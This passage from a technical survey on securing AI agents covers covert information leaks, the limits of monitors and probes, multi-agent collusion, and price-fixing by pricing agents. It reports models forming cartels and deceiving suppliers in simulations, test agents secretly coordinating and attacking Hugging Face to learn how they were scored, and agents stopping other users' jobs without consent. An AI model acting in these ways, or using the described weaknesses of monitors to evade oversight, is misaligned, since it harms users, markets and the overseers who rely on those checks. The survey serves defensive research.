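Existing models may fall well short of this limit. Xu asked nine older models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether a reply to one customer contained another customer's data. When the leaked value was as plausible as the right one, they did no better than chance, as the formula requires. When the leaked value was clearly the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program was always right, but the models were right only 60.9% of the time on average. Adding a sentence that told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average for seven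 of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. So much of that shortfall came from the instructions and can be fixed, but no instruction helps when TV is 0.

### Agents that act at random

A language model usually makes some random choices, so an assistant might choose at random between offering slot 10 and slot 11. The rule as written forbids this because two runs with the same free slots could produce different offers, even though a random choice reveals nothing about the interview. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues replace the rule with statistical independence, meaning that once the task and the free slots are known, the hidden reasons must not change the probability of any offer.

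A single run is not enough to tell whether an agent meets this requirement. Suppose a monitor sees an offer of slot 10. The offer could come from an assistant that tosses a coin or from one that favours slot 10 when there is no interview. Raising the alarm would be wrong for the first assistant, and staying silent would be wrong for the second. The researchers show that such a pair of agents exists for every offer the monitor might see.

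Collecting more messages doesn't help an auditor who never learns what was on the calendar. If interviews occur in half of all weeks, the coin-tossing assistant and one whose choice of slot always reveals whether there is an interview will both offer slot 10 half the time. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* proves in general that an auditor who knows the exact frequency of every message, and even the correct answer to each task, may still be unable to tell whether private facts are leaking. The auditor needs a trusted record of the private facts behind each message.

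With such a record, or by rerunning the agent, an auditor can accumulate evidence but never reach certainty. Xu shows that the number of runs required grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference that the secret makes to the probabilities. If an interview raises the chance of slot 11 from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs on the order of 100 runs with each version of the calendar, or on the order of 10,000 if it raises the chance only to 51%.

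### Nine judges and an audit

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether language models would notice the scheduling leak. They wrote ten versions of the case, varying details such as the slots, the hidden reason and the wording of the task. Nine models judged each version three times, approving or blocking one step at a time. Eight of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, blocked nothing in 30 trials. Kimi K2.6 blocked a step in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 trials where both runs offered the same slot and nothing leaked. All nine models blocked a step that openly forwarded data to an outsider in all 30 trials, so they were not approving everything.

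The researchers then showed each model both runs together. Eight models, now including Kimi, flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17, so most of these models could recognise the leak once they had the second run. The trials cover only ten variations on one case, and the repeats mainly test whether a model gives the same answer each time. The researchers also do not report how often models raise false alarms when shown two harmless runs, which would decide whether a firm could use the method every day.

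None of this shows that real agents leak in this way. To find out, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant in 80 trials, keeping the free slots the same and changing only the hidden reason. They fixed the method in advance and required the model to share times in most trials, because a model that refused to answer could not leak. The model never leaked, which puts the true leak rate below 3.7% at 95% confidence. This result is reassuring, but it may not hold for other models or tasks.

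The first analysis of this experiment reported a leak, which was statistically significant and appeared again with different random seeds. When the researchers read the model's replies, they found it had offered the same slots under both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to occur more often in one condition. They kept the mistake in the paper as a warning that a result depends on α, the choice of which features of a message count as disclosure. Anyone who compares enough features of two sets of messages will find one that differs.

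### Comparing runs

A firm could build this comparison into its guard. Before any email goes out, the guard would run the assistant again on a copy of the calendar in which the interview is an ordinary meeting, then compare the two emails. If the assistant makes no random choices, different offers prove a violation. Identical offers show only that the assistant treated these two calendars alike, and it might still react to a medical appointment. None of the six guards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

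This method needs a real second run. In Xu's experiments, models that received a second run and a rule for comparing it with the first averaged 90.0% accuracy, while models that received the second run alone averaged 65.8%. Models that had to imagine the second run scored 50.4%, no better than chance, because what they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Most often they repeated the value they had seen in the first run. Success also depended on the kind of leak. When Xu used the same method to detect sycophancy, where an assistant's verdict changes with the opinion the user has expressed, individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

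One drawback is that each check needs at least one extra run, and many if the agent's behavior varies randomly. Deciding what to compare is a harder problem. Xu tested a narrow comparison of only the item the user had asked for and a broad one that covered any difference.

| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested item | Leaks caught elsewhere in the reply | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
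| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow comparison misses almost everything outside the requested item, and the broad one would block three-quarters of ordinary replies. Xu proves that the problem gets worse as replies gain more parts that vary harmlessly between runs. If there are many such parts and any of them might carry the leak, even the best choice of parts to compare leaves accuracy close to chance. The method also assumes that the agent behaves the same in a test run as in a real one.

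Comparing two runs shows that information leaks, but not how much. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with a trusted reference agent and accepts the agent if the reference has every leak that the agent has. In one of the paper's examples, the reference reads a guess at a secret and replies only whether the guess is right, so each run reveals one bit. An injected instruction makes the real agent send the whole secret. The agent still passes because, for any two secrets, some guess would make the reference give different replies too.

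### Writing the message from authorised data

The firm can avoid the detection problem by keeping the secret away from whatever writes the message. Lampson proposed doing this for a service's bill by having the customer calculate the amount from published prices. The service may only accept or reject the job.

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) turned the idea into a general method. The computer runs a program once for each level of secrecy. The run that produces public output receives dummy values in place of secret inputs, so its output cannot depend on the secrets. For the scheduling assistant, one run would write the offer using only a list of free and busy slots. A second run would have the full calendar and could update the user's private notes, but could not email anyone else.

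Devriese and Piessens prove that, for simple programs that make no random choices, this method prevents all leaks and preserves the results of any program that never leaked, as long as the program finishes. A monitor of single runs can't guarantee both. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), a paper on information-flow control, explains more generally that because software cannot detect violations of noninterference exactly, methods that avoid false alarms instead change how the program runs so that it cannot leak.

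The method needs an extra run for each level of secrecy. When Devriese and Piessens tested it in a web browser's JavaScript engine, they could trade extra time against extra memory, and some programs ran faster because the runs worked in parallel. For an AI agent, extra runs mean more calls to the model. The assistant also becomes less useful, because the run that writes the offer can't avoid offering a slot right after an interview that may overrun.

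The guarantee depends on keeping the two runs separate. Ordinary software has to prepare the list of free slots, because an assistant with the full calendar could influence the offer by marking certain slots as busy. The run that writes the offer must not read notes left by the other run, and Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls for the same reason. The run that writes the offer must also never wait for the other run, because the delay could reveal information.

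### Fixing the form and the choice

If the recipient needs only a few standard answers, the firm can instead have software rewrite every message in a fixed form. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* tests this on an agent that reads incident reports and tells a second program which of 16 routes each report should take. The reports also contain administrative details that the second program does not need. Software reads the route from the agent's message and passes on only a standard text for that route, or a rejection if it finds no route.

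With 17 possible outputs, a message can carry at most log₂(17), or about 4.1 bits, and the task uses most of that. An agent that names the correct route has no freedom left, so it can reveal a private detail only by naming a wrong route. For a yes-or-no detail that is equally likely either way on every route, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues prove that a message reveals at most twice the error rate, in bits. Their test agent named the wrong route 1.4% of the time, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits. Guesses at the private detail based on the rewritten messages would have been right 49.95% of the time, about the same as chance.

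The agent in this test was a small, old model working on invented records, but the limit holds for any agent with the same error rate, even one that shares a secret key with the recipient. The rewriting changed none of the second program's decisions, but it does not work for recipients that need free text, such as most people who receive email.

A fixed form is also not enough for the scheduling assistant. Even if it reduced every email to a slot number, that number would reveal the interview. Tailor makes the same point about agents that choose between equally good plans, where standard formatting removes differences in presentation but not the choice of plan. A fixed rule, such as "always offer the earliest free slot", has to settle that choice. The authorised data then completely determines the offer, and Pandey and colleagues prove that no violation is possible in that case.

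A guard with a trusted list of free slots can enforce the earliest-slot rule by looking at one run. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new rule is stricter than the original and also blocks an honest assistant that offers slot 11. The drawback is that the user must take the earliest free slot for every meeting, whether or not it suits her.

Proving that a message follows such rules can be slow. Tailor's system attaches a proof to each message, and a small program must accept the proof before the message can affect anything else. With full proofs, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per message. Proving only a sample of messages cut the delay for the rest to about a third of a millisecond, but left them without proofs.

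### A budget for each destination

If the firm cannot remove a channel, it can limit how much information passes through. Lampson suggested this as a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a guard from the company Enclawed that gives each destination an allowance of bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden information each message could carry, and the guard deducts that amount. Once the allowance runs out, the guard delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination. Metere doesn't aim for zero leakage, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or not sending it.

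On its default settings, the guard removed an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the text channels that Metere tested. With every check enforced, it removed 100%. By default, some checks only record problems, because enforcing them may alter or stop legitimate messages. These results come from the guard's whole set of filters, so they don't show what the budget achieves alone. Metere also chose the channels, and an attacker might choose others. For example, a scanner that looks for unusual text would find nothing in an ordinary offer of slot 11.

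The firm could give each supplier a daily allowance of bits and deduct log₂(k) bits whenever the assistant picks among k permitted options. If the allowance is 30 bits and each email uses 3, the assistant can send a supplier ten emails a day, and a 300-bit record takes at least ten days to leave. An accomplice who controls ten addresses, each with its own allowance, could receive the record in one day, so the firm also needs a limit on the total across all destinations. Emails that hide nothing use up the allowance too, because the guard can't tell which choices carry hidden information. This method works only if somebody can count the options, which isn't possible for a freely written email.

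Even an accurate budget limits only how many bits leak, regardless of how much harm they do. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that this matters little for an ordinary program, which doesn't favor one part of a record over another. An agent that understands the data can use its few bits to reveal the most harmful fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If the recipient can already guess which fact is most worth knowing, the agent doesn't need to use any bits to identify it.

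According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only under one of the following conditions:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and the recipient lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact.

The last condition is realistic for the list of salaries, because the harm is spread over 300 bits and a small budget delays most of it. The condition is much harder to meet for a yes-or-no fact, which contains at most one bit, and less if one answer is far more likely. If the firm is short of cash on only 1% of days, learning whether it is short on a given day reveals about 0.08 bits on average.

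An assistant that chooses whether to email a supplier in the morning or the afternoon can leak information through that choice with a single email, so a budget cannot prevent the leak without also blocking the email.

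## Agents that each comply and together do harm

A hidden signal does harm only if somebody acts on it, and the receiver may be another agent whose own actions also pass every check. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use "collusion" for cases in which some of the agents in a group coordinate to steer the result away from the goal the whole group is supposed to serve. Three other patterns can look much the same in a guard's records:

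- Agents react alike to a shared trigger without coordinating, as the simulated purchasing fleet did when a price alert reached all 50 agents.
- Agents coordinate tacitly, each adjusting to what it observes of the others. Two shops may both stop cutting prices because each expects the other to match any cut.
- Responsibility becomes diffuse. Each agent does its own part and leaves a shared duty to the others, so nobody performs it.

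A limit on the agents' combined actions contains the damage when many agents respond to the same trigger, and assigning a neglected duty to one agent can address diffuse responsibility. Neither measure would expose two agents that share a hidden aim.

### When one agent approves another's work

Suppose the finance manager has too many invoices to read, so the firm adds a second agent, the reviewer, to approve payments below $5,000. Accountants call this separation of duties, because no one party can both propose a payment and approve it. The guard enforces it as a sequencing rule:

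1. The assistant proposes to pay an invoice for $3,200 into a new bank account.
2. The guard finds no approval and holds the payment.
3. The reviewer signs an approval for that invoice, amount and account.
4. The guard checks that the signature is valid, that the signer is not the agent that proposed the payment, and that nobody has used the approval before. It then releases the money.

The rule protects the firm only if the reviewer would refuse a bad payment, and the guard doesn't test that. The two agents may share an aim, in which case the reviewer approves whatever the assistant proposes. They may run on the same model and overlook the same signs of fraud. Or both may have taken the new account number from the same forged email. In all three cases, the approval still passes the guard's check.

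Suppose each agent misses 10% of bad invoices. If their misses are independent, both miss a given bad invoice with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always fail on the same invoices, the probability is 10%, and the reviewer adds nothing. For two agents with the same miss rate p, and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad invoices, the firm would pay 10 if the misses were independent, 55 at this correlation, and 100 if the agents always failed together.

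The misses can be correlated even if neither agent influences the other. Suppose a fifth of bad invoices are skilful forgeries, which each agent misses half the time, and both agents catch all the rest. Each agent then misses 10% of bad invoices, but 5% get past both (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), five times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

The firm can measure this by planting 200 fake invoices and counting how many get past both agents. It should expect about two if the agents' misses are independent and about 20 if both agents miss the same ones. The test is poor at detecting collusion, though, because a reviewer that shares the assistant's aim could reject every planted invoice and still approve the ones the assistant wants to pay.

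### Duties that nobody performs

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which approval by a second agent did little good. The experiment compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split a programming job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals, and the researchers measured how much safety each one gave up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written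 by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second job, a program that recommends news articles. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a firm can't predict how a team will behave from the model's results alone or from a team's results on another job.

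In some teams, a coder could not finish a module until a separate reviewer, another coder, or the manager had approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Part of the reason may be that the agents missed the same problems, but the study didn't measure this or test reviewers built on another model.

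Srinivasan and colleagues found more evidence for diffusion of responsibility. They used a language model to check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. On the news job, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

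In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The manager also made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any module. Together these raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, while the lead alone raised it by 26 and the document alone by 15. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

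A guard could require the safety lead's signature before release, but the experiment suggests that the signature matters less than the lead's authority to repair the program. The reviewers could only approve a module or send it back.

### One agent for each user

The coders had common goals, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users and compete for something the users share. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that acts for everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with teams whose agents could message each other.

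| What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

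A guard can enforce a computing budget, but the teams could stay within theirs while wasting much of it on jobs that never finished. Participation also fell as the teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents used tools they had permission to use to stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. A language model judged consent, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so interfering could raise the group's total at one user's expense.

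The fixes that worked differed by setting. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator after gaining a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, the main fix was an instruction never to offer a waiting list or general advice in place of a same-day visit. Together with two others, it raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%.

A fixed rule worked best for group orders. Agents often checked out before reading a message that contained the request, so Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73.1% met the request with this rule and 45.5% without it. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference (47.4%). An intent-blind guard could enforce the message-reading rule, which only constrains the order of actions. The rule works because these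 agents mostly lacked information. An agent that wanted to ignore the request could still read the message and check out anyway.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Firms that sell the same product have conflicting interests too, but this conflict benefits customers. If buyers always choose the cheaper of two sellers, each seller gains by charging slightly less than the other, and prices should fall until they are close to cost. Pricing agents can keep prices higher if each expects the other to respond to any cut. A guard that only enforces a minimum and a maximum price won't block either seller as long as both prices stay within those limits.

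*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without being designed to collude. The term covers tacit coordination, so it is broader than collusion in Nakamura and colleagues' sense. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

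In their experiments, prices depended heavily on what the agents could read. Agents that set a price every period, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices well above cost. Agents that read only a summary of past results, and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods, drove prices down almost to cost. In a related market with two different products, the researchers changed one feature of the setup at a time. The two changes with the largest effects were hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary. The form in which the agent gave its price mattered little. Each variant had only five runs, and results varied widely from run to run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

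The agents' written reasoning fits this account. When they could read the rival's full price history, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed how the rival might respond, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and prices were hidden. Agents with the full history sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because they expected it to lower the rival's future prices.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well high prices hold up when the sellers differ. Two agents that both aimed at long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent aimed only at immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to the other's past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers but fell to 3% with five. When a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one, the markup stayed at 21% because the smaller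 one followed the larger one's lead. Most of the experiments used the older DeepSeek-R1, but the main patterns also appeared with GPT-5-mini.

A seller could apply these findings by withholding its rivals' price histories from its agent, and software can enforce this restriction. But the seller profits from the high prices its customers pay, so it has little reason to adopt the restriction unless a regulator requires it.

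### Agreements between agents

Agents that can email each other may also make open deals. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines. In its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 played five games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization".

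Newer models have varied in whether they collude. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, reports no collusion among the three models in its title, although all of them deceived suppliers. There are few such games, and they cover prices, not deals to divide customers or territories. A model that recognises a simulation may also behave differently in a real market.

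Competition law treats explicit agreements and tacit coordination differently. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Sellers that independently match each other's prices have made no agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare allegation of conspiracy are not enough for a lawsuit to proceed. European Union law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but it lets firms adapt independently to their competitors' conduct.

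Two agents that agree on minimum prices by email give a regulator much more to work with than two that just stop undercutting each other, even if customers pay the same. Authorities can also act against what makes coordination possible. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, targeted information sharing.

### Measuring collusion against a common goal

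Collusion is easier to measure when the agents are supposed to work together, because their result can be compared with what the group should have achieved. Colosseum, a testing framework that Nakamura and colleagues published in February 2026 and have since revised, uses this comparison.

Colosseum describes a job as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, such as which task to take or when to meet, and every choice has a fixed list of options. A formula F gives a score to each complete set of choices x, and the agents' common goal is to make F(x) as high as possible. Let x* be the choices the group makes when nobody colludes, and x′ the choices it makes when a coalition of two or more agents deviates. The coalition is collusive by at least Δ, a positive number, if

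F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ

The difference is called regret. To represent divided loyalties, Nakamura and colleagues treat a colluding agent as if it maximised

(1 − λ)F(x) + λC(x)

where C is the coalition's private goal. An agent with λ = 0 is loyal to the group, and one with λ = 1 ignores the common goal.

The loss to the group doesn't show who gained, so the researchers also calculate how much each agent could have improved its own score by changing only its own choices. The coalition's advantage is the average possible improvement for agents outside it minus the average for its members. Suppose the coalition's two members take the best tasks and could each have gained at most 1 point by choosing differently, while a third agent could have gained 4. The coalition's advantage is then 3 points.

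The agents' jobs were transferring hospital patients, assigning software tasks and scheduling meetings. In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary instructions received a private channel that the others couldn't read. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because about half the models would show some rise by chance if the channel had no effect. A language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the scores rose by at least one point for only two models. When the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both measures rose in 15 models, again counting any rise in advantage and a rise of at least one point in the message score.

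The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Across the models, the correlation between the message score and the coalition's advantage was weak and slightly negative. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents, and it could miss others that gain an advantage while writing nothing suspicious.

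The group's total score can also miss collusion. In the hospital job, the agent that controlled shared supplies could join a coalition that usually gained an advantage, while the hospital's overall result stayed about as good as without collusion. This finding supports checking powerful agents more closely, regardless of the group's total score.

These measures suit a laboratory better than a firm because they require a formula for the common goal and assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong to the coalition. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate. In one example from the private channel, an agent with ordinary instructions acts as a good colleague would, saying which task it is taking and suggesting that the two agents avoid duplicating work.

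### Supposedly isolated agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test coordinated without being instructed to. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

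The incident is evidence about coordination, but it is not a pure case of permitted harm because the attack itself broke rules. The messages are closer to a pure case, since posting them took only the permissions an agent needed to install software. A guard that checked those permissions for each agent separately could have allowed every post.

### Telling collusion from cooperation

A monitor that watches the whole group could look for private messages, matching actions or a shared plan, but honest teams show all of these too. Two coders who agree not to duplicate work would look suspicious, and blocking them would defeat the purpose of having a team.

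*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that published tests can hide this problem. It studies probes, small programs that classify an agent from the numerical activity inside its model. In earlier tests, some agents were instructed to collude and others were not, and some probes separated the two groups almost perfectly. But such a probe might only be detecting the instruction.

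Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees and code reviews in which some agents refused instructions to collude and others coordinated privately for honest reasons. One published probe did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers. Their own version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, so a firm that shut down every flagged agent would also shut down most of the agents that had refused.

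The researchers' best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly when the instructions were in the model's input. After they removed the instructions, the probe scored a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Two other flaws can inflate a detector's results. A detector that runs after a committee has voted can succeed by checking who voted for the colluders' option, but by then the harm may be done. Mohsin and Rahman found that such a rule was almost perfect after the vote and useless before it. Comparing a detector with monitors that read public messages can also make it look better than it is, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the option in public before the vote. Even the best monitor of public positions that the researchers could build caught only 5% of attempts when allowed to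 flag 1% of innocent groups.

Some evidence suggests that a probe can detect the decision itself. In one experiment, agents received identical instructions and each chose whether to join the collusion. With the instructions removed, a probe trained on these choices ranked an agent that joined above one that refused 73% of the time, and caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes also did very well on agents that had learned a collusive goal in training, with no instruction present.

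Even so, a 1% false-alarm rate is high if collusion is rare. If one group in 1,000 colludes, then among 10,000 groups the probe would catch four or five of the ten that collude and flag about 100 innocent ones. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a person to look, but not if it automatically stops the group's work. The firm would also need access to the model's internal activity, which the supplier of a commercial model may not provide.

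The objection is therefore strong against automatic blocking, but some precautions don't require anyone to decide whether agents are colluding. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests, checking agents' claims against shared records significantly reduced the effect of false information from a coalition. The firm's guard could compare the account number on each payment with a supplier register that neither the assistant nor the reviewer can edit. It would hold the $3,200 payment to the new account whether the two agents were colluding, had made the same mistake or had relied on the same forged email.

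## Estimating purpose with a second model

The firm can check an account number against a supplier register, but it has no register for checking whether an email or a payment is what the user wanted. To judge that, it can add a semantic monitor, usually a second language model that estimates what a proposed action means or whether it fits the task. A monitor can stop harmful actions that satisfy every fixed rule, but it also makes mistakes. The firm has to decide how many harmless actions it will let the monitor block in order to catch more harmful ones.

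### What the monitor reads and returns

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find out when the printing firm will deliver the brochures. The assistant writes to the printer and attaches the firm's customer list. The guard's rules allow the email because the printer is in the address book. A semantic monitor would handle it as follows:

1. Software gives the monitor the user's request, some of the history and the proposed email.
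2. The monitor returns a score, s, for how likely the email is to break a policy or go beyond the request. Here it returns 80 out of 100.
3. Software compares the score with a threshold, θ, and blocks the email if s ≥ θ. It blocks this email if the threshold is 50 and sends it if the threshold is 90.

Ray tested monitors of this kind, which he calls judges, with a prompt that asks for a risk score from 0 to 100. One experiment shows why the history matters. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the action and all the wording were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions, in the other. A judge that reads only the action cannot tell the two apart, so it scores 50%. When the judges could also read where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, one with 3 billion scored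 56.1%, and one with 0.5 billion stayed at 50%.

More context can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor got worse at catching "overeager" actions, which go further than the user approved. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the chosen design can't distinguish an identifier the agent looked up from one it invented.

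### Declaring the purpose in advance

The firm could have the user declare a purpose at the start and use fixed code to hold the agent to it, instead of estimating the purpose of each action. Schrock's fingerprint of the stated objective protects only the objective's wording.

Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, goes further by tying an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) explains that the standard cryptographically binds the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but doesn't claim to enforce them. If a user authorises up to $500 at one print shop by Friday, they are protected from a purchase elsewhere, but the agent could still order the wrong brochures.

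The Conseca system has a language model write rules for each task, and fixed code then enforces them. For the question about delivery, the rules might allow one email to the printer with no attachments, and the code would then block the customer list however the assistant justified it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) points out that the enforcement is predictable but the rules are not, since a model writes them. A mistake in the rules affects the whole session, whereas a monitor can make a new mistake at every action. But a monitor can also assess actions nobody expected when the session began.

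Both methods have trouble with harm that builds up, as the purpose check did in Pandey and colleagues' calendar test.

### The best possible trade-off

Ray's theorem about which rules a guard can enforce assumed that the guard's facts were always right. Another of his theorems covers a judge that can be wrong. Let I be the information available before the action, and let β be the highest miss rate the firm will accept. Among all the ways of using I that miss at most a share β of violations, one has the lowest false-block rate. Ray writes this rate as

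roc_I(β)

and the curve it traces as β changes is the frontier. The result comes from a 1933 theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. It says that the best gate blocks an action when

P(I | violation) / P(I | harmless) ≥ k

where k depends on β. The reasoning resembles packing a bag of limited size. Each possible value of I that the gate blocks catches some violations and stops some harmless actions. The gate should therefore start with the values that catch the most violations for each harmless action stopped, and continue until it has caught enough.

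In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of harmless actions and violations are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 2.5 respectively. A gate that misses 10% of violations has to block about 11% of harmless actions. The share of harmless actions it has to block rises to 20% if it misses 5% of violations, and to 43% if it misses 1%.

No wrapper that uses the same information can do better than the frontier. Votes, repeated questions and extra thresholds are all ways to choose which values of I to block, and the frontier already covers every such choice. Xu's lower limit on the sum of the two error rates follows from the same fact.

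The theorem allows for improvement when I is a weak judge's score, since a stronger judge may extract more information from the same email and reach a better frontier. But if I is everything in the email and the history, no model can do better than the frontier for that text. To go beyond it, the firm has to supply another fact, such as who gave the instruction or whether a file is confidential.

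### A certificate and 23 judges

The firm also needs a way to choose the threshold. Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets it from the scores of known violations. With n known violations and a target miss rate of δ for a single action, the threshold is the score in position

⌊(n + 1)δ⌋

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 violations and a target of 10%, the firm uses the tenth-lowest score. A new violation then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, averaged over the sets of examples the firm might have collected. This holds whatever the distribution of scores, as long as the new violations are of the same kind as the known ones.

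The certificate doesn't limit how many harmless actions the guard blocks, and with too few examples the guard can meet it only by blocking everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, because with fewer the threshold's position among the ranked violations rounds down to zero. If the 5% has to cover a whole task of 20 steps, Ray's simplest method allows a miss rate of 0.25% at each step, which requires at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by 20, but the firm then needs records of comparable tasks.

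Ray compared 23 judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.5, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of the instructions, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker's goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user request between 66.0% and 85.8% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better.

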